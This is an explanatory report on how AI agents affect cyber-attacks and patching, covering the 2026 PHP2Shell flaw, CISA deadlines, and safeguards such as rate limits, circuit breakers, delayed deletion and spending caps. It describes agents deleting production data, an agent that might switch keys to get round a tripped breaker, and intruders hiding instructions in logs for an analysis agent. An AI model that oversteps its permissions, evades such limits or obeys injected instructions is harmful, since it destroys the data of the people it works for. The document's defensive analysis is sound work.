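| Method | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| From the patch | −7 days | 2 days |
| From publication | −5 days | 3 days |
| From the database entry | −20 days | −12 days |
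| From the database entry, with negative numbers set to zero | 6 days | 0 days |
| From the patch, leaving out A and B | 21 days | 15 days |

An analyst could correctly report any of these numbers as the average time-to-exploit. If the first attack on flaw E had come after three years instead of 45 days, the mean time from patch to first attack would be 203 days, but the median would still be 2 days.

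If agents let attackers use C, D and E on the day of the patch, the mean falls from −7 to about −19 days. If nobody has agents but a spy agency discovers flaw D 90 days before the patch, the mean falls from −7 to −28. One more zero-day therefore lowers the mean more than agents that make every attack that came after the patch immediate.

A better test of agents' effect would be the median delay among flaws that attackers first used after the patch, calculated by the same rules every year. In the example, this median falls from 15 days to zero with agents and rises to 23.5 days with the spy agency. It would still miss many later attacks, because it includes only the first attack on each flaw. It would also leave out the PaperCut flaws, because other attackers had used them before the patch.

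### Most published flaws never count

Time-to-exploit covers only the small minority of flaws that somebody has attacked. Chauvin, who co-wrote an earlier article on AI's hacking abilities with the research organization Epoch AI, compares three numbers for 2025. About 48,000 flaws were public that year, some 4,000 of them rated "critical". The US cyber-security agency CISA added around 240 flaws to its catalogue of those known to have been used in attacks.

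That is one exploited flaw for every 200 published, or one for every 17 critical ones. These ratios are rough because CISA also adds older flaws and can't list attacks nobody has noticed. Not all attacks need a software flaw. In 2025, exploits began 32% of the intrusions whose starting point Mandiant could identify. Others began with a deceptive phone call or a stolen password.

Chauvin thinks that attackers leave most critical flaws alone mainly because they don't have time to exploit them all. Agents would remove that limit, so he expects attackers to end up exploiting every exploitable flaw. If he is right, and the "critical" rating is a good guide to which flaws are exploitable, attackers could exploit about 17 times as many flaws a year.

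Cheaper exploits would also make small targets profitable, such as the program with 50 customers in the earlier example. Vauda writes in *Failure got cheap* that this is the main thesis of a 2025 paper by Carlini and colleagues.

The security company Root Evidence (2026) disagrees with Chauvin. It argues that criminals run a business and ignore most flaws because their existing methods work well enough. If so, AI might even reduce the share of flaws they use.

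Some older data support this view. Mandiant knew of no attacks on 72% of the flaws disclosed in 2023 that had a published exploit or demonstration. That share should have been much lower if attackers were only waiting for somebody to write the exploit. But attackers may still need to do a lot of skilled work to use a published exploit. Help Net Security reports that attackers used a flaw in a WordPress payment plugin soon after an exploit appeared. They took much longer to use a flaw in Fortinet's network software, despite immediate publicity, because they had to get past several protections. Agents could make the most difference to flaws like the Fortinet one.

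One early count of flaws discovered by AI comes from VulnCheck, which examined Anthropic's list of 1,611 findings. The Next Web reports that 126 of these had become published flaws and that only one was confirmed to have been exploited. That is 0.8%, close to the rough figure of 0.5% for all flaws. VulnCheck concluded that flaws found by AI don't currently seem more likely to be exploited than others, according to UC Today's *Cyber Apocalypse Overblown?*. However, this count doesn't test Chauvin's prediction, which is about attackers using agents to exploit flaws, regardless of who found them.

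If Chauvin is right, time-to-exploit could be badly misleading. If attackers' agents started using a sixth flaw, whose patch came out two years ago and which nobody had bothered to attack, the mean in the example would rise from −7 to 116 days. Attacks would seem slower, even though attackers could use more flaws than before.

### The autumn of 2026

Mandiant's series ends in 2025, so it misses the period when attackers had the most capable agents. The only figures for that period are cruder counts of attacks, which don't measure their speed.

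On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks in several sectors since September (*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, 2026). The attackers run agents with software designed for authorized security tests, which they combine with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, 2026).

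The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were new and that the agents' tools gave typical attackers no new capability. It said good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. But it described the agents as faster, cheaper and more thorough than human attackers working without them. It wrote that a forgotten key that "might once have gone unnoticed for years can be found in minutes", and the accounting firm's key is this kind of defect.

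The UK cyber agency's warning of "a marked rise" in AI-driven attacks is an expert judgement, not a measurement. Defenders probably also notice a larger share of agents' attacks, because these are noisier than a careful human's. Some attacks caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold for later, according to *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026).

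Three weeks earlier, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise along with the number of flaws that vendors were finding. Both statements can be true if attackers were mostly using agents against old weaknesses and had not yet begun exploiting the newly discovered ones.

According to *Double Trouble* (2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is about 52 a day, up from fewer than seven. The count of people whose personal data leaked over roughly half a year reached about 260 million, more than twice Japan's population, so it must include many people more than once.

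Reports rose eightfold, which is too large a rise to dismiss, but the number of attacks may not have risen as much. Some of the break-ins may have happened earlier, and one attack on a shared supplier could lead many of its customers to report a breach. News of the attacks may also have prompted companies to check their systems. Investigators think many of the attacks involved AI, but the total doesn't separate those from the rest.

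Even where AI contributed to attacks, it may not have made them faster. News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks* argues that the Japanese language used to make companies in Japan difficult targets for foreign hackers, and that AI has removed this obstacle. That would bring more attacks on Japan even if each took as long as before. Paganini (2026), in *Three Japan-Focused Cyberattacks Show How Hackers Use AI*, finds that AI helped the attackers work at a larger scale, but that old systems and weak security were still essential to their success. The wave also reached South Korea, as Sim and Teo (2026) report in *Millions of personal records in Japan, South Korea exposed*, so the loss of Japan's language barrier can't be the whole explanation.

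### More attacks, with less certainty about speed

The statistics best support the claim that attacks have become more common. The British and Japanese evidence comes from different agencies and covers overlapping months, and agents are a plausible cause in both countries. The same criminals could be attacking more organizations, so there may not be more attackers. Judging by the Japanese reports, harm has probably increased too, but nobody has published a good estimate of how much of it would have happened without AI.

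The claim that agents sped up attacks rests mainly on individual cases such as PaperCut and on the NCSC's judgement. It may well be true, but the fall from 63 days to −7 is poor evidence for it. Mandiant's next average won't settle the question unless Mandiant also publishes how long attackers took after each patch.

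## What happens to patching when attacks come first?

When attackers use a flaw before its patch exists, patching quickly still keeps later attackers out, but it doesn't remove anyone already inside. An organization then has to patch its systems and search them for intruders at the same time. In October 2026, website owners around the world faced this problem because of PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in the programming language PHP.

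### From discovery to the search for intruders

Patching usually starts when a researcher finds a flaw and reports it privately to the software's maintainers. Everyone who knows about the flaw keeps it secret under an embargo while the maintainers write a patch, which they release with a public notice. Each organization that uses the software then tests and installs the patch and, if attackers may have already exploited the flaw, looks for signs of an attack.

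| Step | PHP2Shell | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | First signs in 2024; a working attack in August 2026 | About two years |
| Private report | 11 August to the formal advisory of 27 August | 16 days |
| Writing the patch | 11 August to 18 October | 68 days |
| Embargo | 11 August to the leak of 20 October | 70 days |
| Packaging and release | 18 to 21 October | 3 days |
| Testing and installation | 21 October to the US government's deadline of 29 October | 8 days |
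| Search for intruders | US government guidance | Up to 3 days |

Several of these steps overlapped. The dates up to the release come from the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) and from Alexandre Daubois's *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (2026). The foundation is a nonprofit that pays some of PHP's developers, and Daubois is on the team that handles reports of flaws.

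Ten weeks is not unusually long for an embargo. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws, gives vendors 90 days.

Installation is harder to time because some owners never install the patch. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found that organizations had fully fixed only about 54% of the flaws it examined in firewalls and similar equipment within the year, and took a median of 32 days. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. Just before the patches came out, only 85,000 of them had the latest version, and at least 758,000 had versions too old to receive official patches. The 85,000 figure is probably an undercount, since many servers don't reveal their version. Researchers at Cisco estimate that about half of the vulnerable systems may not get a patch.

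### A two-year-old warning and a leak

The more serious of the two flaws arose when a request used up its allowed memory. The PHP Foundation explains that this could interrupt PHP while it was still preparing some data, and PHP might later use that data as if it were complete. An attacker who caused this deliberately could run commands on the server without a password. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) lists every version from 5.4.0 as affected. That version came out in 2012, so the bug had existed for about 14 years, although Daubois has not seen a working exploit for the oldest versions.

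A developer noticed the first signs of the flaw in 2024, while fixing another problem that an outside audit had found. The security team considered several repairs, but each might break existing programs, give attackers a new way to crash servers, or force changes to many add-ons that other people maintained. Nobody had shown how to exploit the flaw, and the team needed a consensus, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure". The security team is now changing its rules so that it can decide by majority.

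The team learned how serious the flaw was on 11 August 2026, when a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a reliable attack that needed no special conditions. OpenAI reported the same underlying cause that day, and the security company Wiz did so on 24 August. From then on, the foundation's security staff put this repair ahead of everything else.

The patch was due on Thursday, 22 October, but the embargo broke on Tuesday. Daubois lists four disclosures: an anonymous post on the forum Hacker News, a screenshot of Calif's exploit tool, a short video of an attack, and public confirmation from another security firm, watchTowr. PHP's maintainers announced a release for Wednesday and reserved the right to publish even sooner, as Redmond (2026) reports in *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)*.

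Early on Wednesday, Chainguard, a company that supplies ready-made software packages, published the patch before the agreed time. The PHP Foundation complained that attackers could study the patch while everyone else was still waiting for it. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that reports of attacks justified publishing early. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that those reports don't hold up. PHP released the patches to everyone at 14:00 UTC.

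### Early attempts, few confirmed break-ins

Someone may have known how to exploit the flaws before the leak. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt on 17 October, four days before the patches. OffSeq, which runs decoy servers, saw its first suspicious request about 16 hours before the patches, after the leak had begun. It is less sure about that request than about later ones, which contained a telltale field that its decoys had not received in the previous six weeks.

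*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attempts became common soon after the release. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that one research group had counted more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses in 70 countries by the morning of 26 October. The busiest hour so far was that same morning. Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity recorded 35 successful break-ins on his decoys and had evidence linking each to a particular request.

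Karimi had set up those decoys to be easy to attack, so his result proves that the exploit can work but not that it works on most servers. The security company Sophos wrote on 26 October that the mass attacks many people had expected hadn't happened. Unit 42 had linked a break-in at a European government agency to PHP2Shell but withdrew the claim because it couldn't confirm how the attackers got in.

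Two days later, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls after using the flaws against targets in four countries. So a week after the release, break-ins had occurred, but far fewer than the number of PHP servers would have allowed. Time-to-exploit was minus four days if measured to the first known attempt, and about plus five if measured to the first publicly confirmed break-ins.

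The quiet week is some evidence against the idea that agents can quickly turn any defect into a working attack. The PaperCut attacker needed about four hours, but a PHP2Shell exploit had to run out of memory at the right moment on servers with different settings. On the night of the leak, the PHP Foundation examined several supposed exploits and found none that worked. The people who published them had only a rumor and a video to work from, and others may have succeeded without publishing.

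This protection may not last. SC Media UK reports that the security firm Trail of Bits has built, but not released, an exploit that works on ordinary servers under normal load. An attacker could build one too and would have no reason to announce it.

### The queue for installation

A patch does nothing until somebody installs it. Suppose 120 urgent fixes arrive each week and a team can install 100. The backlog grows by 20 a week and reaches 1,040 after a year. If the team installs fixes in order of arrival, a fix that arrives then waits more than ten weeks. That wait is the same whether the vendor took an hour or a month to write the fix.

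A team can get into this position suddenly. In a simple model where fixes arrive at random and take varying amounts of time to install, the average time from arrival to installation is

1 / (fixes the team can install per week − fixes that arrive per week)

weeks. For a team that can install 100, this is under three hours when 40 arrive each week, 17 hours when 90 arrive, and a full week when 99 arrive. At 120, the backlog grows without limit. The journalist Nicole Perlroth, whom McAfee (2026) quotes in *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington*, says that AI has tripled the pace at which people discover flaws. If that raised a team's workload from 40 fixes a week to 120, a team with plenty of spare time would never catch up.

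The team could still protect itself fairly well by choosing which fixes to install first. Attackers are known to have used only about one in 200 of the flaws published in 2025. If five of the week's 120 fixes are for flaws that attackers will soon use, and the team can tell which ones, it can install those five on the first day and the rest later. Its safety then depends on predicting which flaws attackers will use, and that will get harder if agents let attackers use flaws they would once have ignored.

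Maintainers also have a queue of reports to check. Between 1 July and 21 October, PHP's security team published 15 flaws and dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid or duplicates, or that it couldn't reproduce. According to *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026), a person reads each report and tries to reproduce the problem before the team decides. AI tools help sort the reports, but the PHP Foundation says AI-assisted research is also why the team receives so many more of them.

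### Do shorter deadlines help?

The US cyber-security agency, CISA, sets patching deadlines for civilian federal agencies, which until recently often had three weeks. For example, NIST's *CVE-2025-54236*, an entry in the government's database of flaws, shows that CISA listed a flaw in Adobe's shopping software on 24 October 2025 and required agencies to act by 14 November.

On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) replaced those rules, partly because it thinks AI may shorten the time between a patch and an attack. Under the new directive, the deadline depends on four questions:

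- Can outsiders reach the system from the internet?
- Do attackers already use the flaw?
- Could an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attack give total control of the system?

If all four answers are yes, the agency has three days to fix the flaw and must also check for a break-in, as CyberScoop reports. Agencies have up to 60 days in other urgent cases, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, and the least dangerous flaws can wait until the next major upgrade. Agencies must meet the new deadlines by 7 December 2026.

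*CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". It also says the guidance doesn't cover flaws that attackers use before CISA lists them, or flaws with no patch. PHP2Shell was in both categories on 17 October. Federal News Network's *CISA gives agencies days to patch critical PHP bugs* (2026) reports that agencies had until 29 October, twelve days after the first known attempt.

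The directive's permission to postpone less dangerous fixes is probably more useful than its deadlines, because it shortens the queue without requiring more hours from the team. How much shorter the queue gets depends on how many flaws qualify for the shortest deadline. Tenable, which sells software for managing flaws, calculates that 83% of the flaws attackers already use give them total control, and advises agencies to expect the accompanying check for intruders to be routine work.

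### Keeping a secret for ten weeks

An embargo is less likely to leak if it is shorter or if fewer people know about the flaw. Suppose each person who knows has a one-in-10,000 chance of leaking it in any week. By the triggering formula, the chance of a leak over ten weeks is about 10% with 100 people and 63% with 1,000. Halving the length of the embargo reduces the risk by the same amount as halving the number of people.

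AI adds another reason to patch quickly, because keeping a defect secret is less useful when outsiders can discover it. Three groups reported the same PHP problem within two weeks. All three were auditing PHP or similar software for defensive reasons, but attackers can run the same kind of search without reporting what they find.

PHP's maintainers could not simply have published a notice in August, though, because they had no patch yet and the notice would have shown every attacker where to look. Keeping the patch from more companies would also have been risky, because when hosting companies learn about a patch at the same time as everyone else, their customers stay exposed while they prepare it. Laravel, whose hosting services run many PHP applications, was working with the PHP Foundation before the release so that patched versions would reach its customers quickly.

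The secret lasted from 11 August until it leaked two days before the planned release, by which time many outside companies knew. It would therefore especially help to shorten the time between telling those companies and releasing the patch. According to Daubois, the patch last changed on 18 October, and the foundation says it couldn't release the patch immediately after the leak because staff were still packaging it. If maintainers build and test the packages automatically as they write the patch, they can tell outside companies later and release sooner after a leak.

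### Installing at once, or blocking attacks for a while

According to InfoQ, many operators were still finding out on the day of the release whether they ran PHP, where to get the right package, and how to check that it had installed properly. Automatic installation avoids all three problems, but it doesn't help the owners of the 758,000 addresses on unsupported versions, who must upgrade or find an unofficial patch.

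Automatic installation also means that a bad patch can reach millions of machines before anyone withdraws it, as CrowdStrike's faulty update did in 2024. If testing would catch a bad patch, it is worth the delay when

chance the patch causes an outage × cost of the outage > chance of a break-in during testing × cost of the break-in.

A small online shop that installs a patch without testing it might face a 2% chance of a $5,000 outage, which costs $100 on average. If testing for three days adds a 3% chance of a $20,000 break-in, the delay costs $600 on average, so the shop should install the patch immediately. For a bank's payment system, a 2% chance of a $50 million outage costs $1 million on average. If the same delay adds a 0.5% chance of a $100 million break-in, it costs $500,000 on average, so the bank should test first. But if attackers' agents raise the chance of a break-in above 1%,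 the bank should install the patch immediately too. It could reduce both risks by testing for three hours instead of three days, or by updating a few servers first.

Until it can install a patch, an organization can try to block the attack. The maintainers said there was no complete way to block PHP2Shell, according to Barnes (2026), in *PHP Security Releases Fix Two Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*. Partial measures existed, but much of the advice that spread after the leak was wrong. Daubois found that the most repeated suggestion, turning off one setting for file uploads, applied only to the less serious flaw, and that none of the articles he read mentioned the measure that the official advisory put first. An owner who followed the popular advice might have felt safe and waited longer to install the patch.

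Disconnecting a system is a cruder measure that doesn't require anyone to understand the flaw. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October. Under CISA's directive, removing a system from the internet can give an agency more time to patch it. A hospital can't do without its patient records, though a ministry can probably manage for a day without its public website.

### Can AI write the patches?

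AI can already write many patches quickly. The US defence research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. The competing systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted in open-source programs and patched 43 of them. They took 45 minutes on average. Models have improved greatly since then, so current systems would probably do better on the same test.

PHP2Shell was much harder to repair. PHP used to abandon whatever it was doing when a request ran out of memory. To make this safe, developers would have had to check every function that uses memory, so they instead changed PHP to usually finish its current step before it stops. This change touched 390 files. The PHP Foundation says people worked on every patch, although it used AI to check reports and exploits.

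A faster programmer might have shortened the 68 days of writing, but would have done less to shorten the delay since 2024. The security team had several possible repairs then and couldn't agree on which drawback to accept. An AI system might have made the choice easier by estimating how many add-ons each repair would break, but somebody would still have had to decide to break them.

Patching quickly also helps less if the patch is incomplete. On 19 November, PHP's maintainers fixed seven more critical flaws, including an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Another flaw had become public two days after the October release and went unpatched for almost four weeks (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). Administrators who had rushed to update in October had to update again.

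Researchers should therefore check more than whether an AI-written patch stops the original attack. They could have an AI system patch 100 old flaws, then count how many patched programs still fail in some related way or break other people's software within six months. They should do the same with the patches that people wrote, since those also fail. If the AI patches are just as reliable, maintainers could clear their backlog much faster, but more patches would be waiting to be installed.

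### The outages of November 2026

In mid-November, several large American systems failed within six days. Microsoft's email service went down on 12 November, affecting users in more than 70 countries. The next day, the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights nationwide for the longest period since 2001. On 16 November, customers of several large banks had trouble reaching their accounts, and on 17 November a classified network at the National Security Agency failed.

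The explanations given for the outages were mundane, though many people suspected an attack. *Patch Me If You Can* (Kuo, 2026) lists a network upgrade, a router, a software release and an internal update. Some of these changes may have been urgent repairs. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes reports that the NSA and banks blamed the outages on rushed fixes for flaws that AI had found.

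The evidence for this explanation is thin. McAfee traces it to a *Washington Sun* story, which relied on three anonymous sources for what the NSA and bank executives had told members of Congress. The NSA and the banks also have some reason to prefer it, since a failure during an urgent repair sounds more responsible than one during routine work.

Even so, haste very likely causes some outages. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, reports that some patches for AI-found flaws have made systems fail, and former security officials gave a similar warning in DiMolfetta's *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (2026). Nobody has published how many outages a normal month of patching causes. With that number, one could tell whether November had unusually many outages or just better-known victims.

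The outages are a reason to test important patches, install them in stages and keep a way to reverse them, but a poor reason to patch more slowly in general. Staff usually notice an outage within minutes and repair it within hours or days, while an intruder can stay in a network unnoticed for months.

### Starting from the assumption of a break-in

If the administrator of a government web server installed the PHP patch on the last permitted day, attackers had had at least twelve days to get in, counting from the first known attempt. The patch would not have removed anyone already inside, so the administrator can't treat a successful update as the end of the incident. It is safer to assume that someone got in and look for evidence to the contrary.

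CISA's guidance puts the work in this order:

| Hours after CISA lists the flaw | What the agency does |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | Decides whether the emergency rules apply, works out which systems are at risk, and sets up a way to communicate that doesn't rely on them |
| 2–24 | Copies the evidence, then installs the patch |
| 6–24 | Starts to isolate the systems at risk |
| 24–48 | Looks for unauthorized access, stolen data and hidden ways back in |
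| 48–72 | Writes a report and decides what to do next |

The agency copies evidence before it patches because some traces exist only in a computer's memory, and restarting the machine erases them. But copying first leaves the flaw open for longer. The PaperCut attacker took over some networks within minutes of the first break-in, so an agency that spends most of a day copying evidence by hand may give an attacker enough time to do the same.

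Copying evidence is one of the best steps to automate. A program can save the memory and logs of every vulnerable server within minutes, and it does little harm if some of those servers weren't compromised. Programs can also list which machines run the old version, install a patch that has passed its tests, and confirm that the new version is running. They can search logs for known signs of an attack, but an empty result doesn't prove that no one got in.

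Isolating a server is riskier to automate. It is easy to reverse, but it stops whatever the server was doing and may alert an intruder that they have been noticed. An organization could decide in advance to let software disconnect its public website without approval, but not its payroll system or emergency phones. Deleting suspicious files, wiping servers and replacing every password at once should wait for a person's approval, because a mistake can destroy evidence or lock out the staff responding to the attack.

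An agent could do much of the analysis, since people are slow at comparing thousands of log entries. It should be able to read copies of the logs but not change the live systems. An intruder could hide instructions for the agent in the logs, for example by putting them in a web request. If the agent holds an administrator's key, the intruder might be able to use that key through the agent.

The search also has to cover whatever the intruder could have taken. Suppose the accounting firm's website ran on a vulnerable PHP server that could read the shared drive. The patch would keep the next attacker out, but an earlier attacker could already have copied the reporting tool's key from the shared note. Until the firm replaces that key, the earlier attacker may still be able to delete every client folder with it.

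## How do rate limits, circuit breakers and delays buy time?

The accounting firm can limit how many folders anyone deletes in a minute, even though it can't replace a key it has forgotten. Rate limits work well when the harm consists of many small actions, but they don't stop a single destructive command. Protecting against that requires a delay before the command takes effect or a copy of the data somewhere else.

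### Rate limits

Many rate limits use a method called the token bucket. A service keeps a store of permits, and each action uses one up. The store holds at most *b* permits and gains *r* new ones a minute. When it is empty, the service rejects further actions until another permit arrives. When it is full, the service discards any new permits, so an agent that has been idle all night can't save them up. In *t* minutes, an agent can therefore take at most

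*b* + *r* × *t*

actions.

Without a limit, an agent that sends ten wrong $5 refunds a second costs the company $60,000 in the 20 minutes before staff stop it. If the limit stores up to *b* = 20 permits and adds *r* = 6 a minute, the agent uses up the stored permits in about two seconds and can then send one refund every ten seconds. At most 20 + 6 × 20 = 140 refunds go out, and the company loses at most $700.

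The store exists because legitimate work comes in bursts. Tarjan explains in *Scaling your API with rate limiters* that the payments company Stripe lets customers briefly exceed their normal rate during events such as a flash sale. A company can base *b* on its largest ordinary burst and *r* on its busiest ordinary hour, but it can't set either much lower without delaying refunds that customers are owed. An agent that sends wrong refunds at the usual pace therefore never reaches the limit, so rate limits help most when a malfunctioning agent works much faster than normal.

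Tarjan recommends first running a new limit without enforcing it, to see what it would block. Stripe's main limit rejected millions of requests in a single month, especially from customers' runaway test scripts.

A rate limit also has to count the right thing. AWS's *Request throttling for the Amazon EC2 API* describes two limits on deleting the virtual servers that customers rent through EC2. One counts requests and the other counts the servers affected, because a single request can name hundreds of servers.

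AWS sets these limits to keep the service fast and fair for all its customers, and they are far too high to protect any one customer's data.

| Action | Permits stored | New permits per second | Most possible in 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start servers | 1,000 | 2 | 3,400 |
| Delete servers | 1,000 | 20 | 25,000 |
| Delete disks | 100 | 5 | 6,100 |
| Delete backup copies of disks | 100 | 5 | 6,100 |

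A company with 800 servers could lose all of them in the first second. To prevent this, it could send its agents' requests through its own program that enforces a lower rate limit.

The company must also decide what happens if that program crashes. Tarjan advises letting requests through, which makes sense for a payments company that would rather handle too many requests than none. For deletions, it is usually safer to block all requests until the counter works again, even if some old files stay on the drive for an extra day.

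### Circuit breakers

A rate limit slows a malfunctioning agent, whereas a circuit breaker stops it. Michael Nygard's book *Release It!* popularized circuit breakers in software, according to Martin Fowler's *Circuit Breaker* (2014). The breaker is a small program between an application and a service it uses. After too many requests have failed, the breaker stops passing them on, so the application wastes no more time on them and the service can recover.

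Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* describes three states. Their names come from electrical circuits, where current flows only when the circuit is closed.

- Closed: Requests go through, and the breaker counts the failures. If there are too many within a set period, the breaker opens. It resets the count regularly, so that occasional failures don't add up.
- Open: Every request fails immediately, without reaching the service. A timer starts.
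- Half-open: When the timer runs out, the breaker lets a few trial requests through. If enough of them succeed in a row, it closes. If one fails, it opens again and the timer restarts.

Engineers choose the failure threshold at which a circuit breaker opens. Fowler's simplest version opens after five consecutive failures, and he suggests a 50% failure rate as an alternative. Microsoft (2025) lists settings that open the breaker for five seconds when at least 10% of calls in a 30-second window fail, provided the window contains at least 100 calls. An agent that makes ten calls a second makes 300 in that time, so 30 failures are enough. At three calls a second, it makes only 90, so the breaker never opens, even if every call fails. A company that copied these settings for a slow agent would add a hidden defect to its safeguards.

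Failed requests can be a useful sign that something is wrong with an agent. If it tries one key after another, a circuit breaker set to trip at five refusals can stop it. But the accounting firm's key has such broad permissions that it causes no errors, so the firm needs a breaker that counts deletions.

Suppose the drive holds 720 client folders and the agent deletes six a second. Staff rarely delete more than ten in an hour, so the firm sets the breaker to open after 30 deletions within five minutes. It opens after five seconds, when about 4% of the folders are gone, and alerts the administrator. If the alert names the key and the folders, nobody has to spend 40 minutes asking around.

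The usual way of resetting the breaker would undo much of this. Suppose the timer runs for ten minutes and the breaker then allows three trial deletions. All three succeed because the drive is working, so the breaker closes and the agent deletes another 30 folders in five seconds.

| Safeguard | Client folders deleted after 40 minutes |
|---|---|
| None | 720 |
| Breaker that closes after three successful deletions | 129 |
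| Breaker that only a person can close | 30 |

The trial requests test whether the drive works, but the firm needs to know whether anybody wanted the deletions. Microsoft recommends a manual override for services whose recovery time varies a lot. Only a person should be able to close a breaker that counts an agent's deletions.

Microsoft also suggests that an application could try another way to do its task while the breaker is open. This is reasonable if developers chose the alternative in advance, but an agent might switch to a different key. The firm's breaker should therefore count deletions by all keys together, and its error message should tell the agent to stop and contact the administrator.

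False alarms are the main drawback. If the firm removes 200 former clients' folders every January, the breaker opens at the 30th, and the administrator has to raise the threshold for the afternoon. If this happened every week, she would probably raise it permanently. Software can adjust the threshold to recent activity instead, but if an agent's deletions increased gradually, the threshold might rise with them.

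### One command inside every limit

A rate limit has to allow at least one action, and a circuit breaker that counts deletions can't open before the first one, so neither would have stopped the single request that erased PocketOS's data.

Delayed deletion would have helped, because the service hides the data immediately but erases it later, so people can still undo the command. In the inequality *h* + *r* < *s*, the delay lengthens the spread, *s*. For PocketOS, it would have lengthened *s* from nine seconds to two days. Abdelwahab sums up Railway's approach as making destructive actions slow and recoverable ones fast.

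A two-day delay before deletion becomes permanent may be too short. If an agent deletes something at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the data disappears at 6 p.m. on Sunday, when many offices are empty. Roboflow, which makes image recognition tools, keeps deleted projects for 30 days, including those that programs delete through its API, but its *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows* adds that users can empty the trash immediately. An agent trying to free up space might do this too, so a company should reserve that permission for people.

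Delays can protect against mistakes other than deletion. A company could send its refunds once a day and hold emails to outsiders for ten minutes. Staff could then cancel 12,000 wrong refunds before any money left the account, although customers would wait longer for the correct ones. Delayed deletion doesn't help if an agent overwrites the figures in a spreadsheet, because the agent hasn't deleted anything. The company would need earlier versions of the file.

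Backups help if nobody notices the loss before the delay ends. The key that can delete the original must not be able to delete the backups, wherever they are stored. On EC2, for instance, a key with permission to delete both disks and their backup copies could remove thousands of each in 20 minutes. Restoring a nightly backup loses up to a day's work, whereas undoing a delayed deletion should lose nothing.

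A narrow key prevents the harmful command altogether if it limits both what the agent can do and where. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* points out that even Railway's narrowest type of key allowed any action within one environment. So a key for changing a live website's address could also be used to delete the site's disks.

Keys can also be set to expire quickly. Railway's newer connection for AI tools issues short-lived keys, and users choose which projects each tool can reach. The accounting firm's key sat in a shared note for up to eighteen months before the clerk borrowed it. If it had expired after an hour, it would have been useless to her and to any agent that found it.

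Staged release limits the harm from a bad change by applying it to a small part of a system first. It works less well for agents themselves, because their mistakes vary from one request to the next, than for a change an agent has already prepared, which stays the same throughout the release. For example, if an agent prepares new prices for 5,000 products, the company can apply the first 50 and wait an hour. Somebody then has that hour to spot a misplaced decimal point while it affects only 1% of the products.

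Railway collects changes to a customer's systems, shows the customer what they will alter, and applies them only after the customer confirms. Abdelwahab writes that destructive operations by Railway's own agent wait for this review. But a review works only if somebody reads the changes carefully, and Alexey Grigorev approved the command that deleted his course platform.

### Spending caps

A spending cap limits how much a company pays for its agents' computing, which helps when an agent gets stuck in an expensive loop. It is a weak defence against other harm, because a request that deletes a database costs almost nothing. If each step costs two cents, a cap of $50 a day allows 2,500 steps. An agent could use them to send 2,500 wrong refunds of $5 each in about four minutes, and the company would lose $12,500.

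A monthly cap works like a token bucket that refills once a month, so an agent could spend the whole budget on the first night, before anyone came to work.

Some settings that look like caps only send warnings. Guildwise HQ's *Provider spend caps as the last brake for an AI agent team* (2026) explains that OpenAI's spending alerts don't stop anything, while a separate hard limit makes further requests fail. Anthropic lets a customer set a monthly limit for the whole organization and limits for individual workspaces.

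Google introduced hard spending caps for projects using its Gemini models in March 2026, seven months after a billing error left some developers with bills of more than $70,000, according to PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* (2026). Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* also describes a cap on each customer's whole account. That cap rises automatically as the customer moves to higher usage tiers, so the customer still needs to set a cap for each project.

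On 27 July, Google Cloud (2026) announced a preview of similar caps for a few of its services. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* warns that a cap doesn't take effect instantly, because the cost figures arrive late. If agents spend $100 a minute and the figures are 15 minutes behind, the agents exceed the cap by $1,500. Each cap covers only one service in one project. If an administrator lifts a cap by hand, it doesn't apply again that month unless they raise the amount, so lifting one to restore a service may leave that service without a cap for weeks.

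AWS is testing caps with a limited number of customers. When a project reaches its limit, AWS stops everything in it but keeps the data. If the customer does nothing for 90 days, AWS deletes the data permanently.

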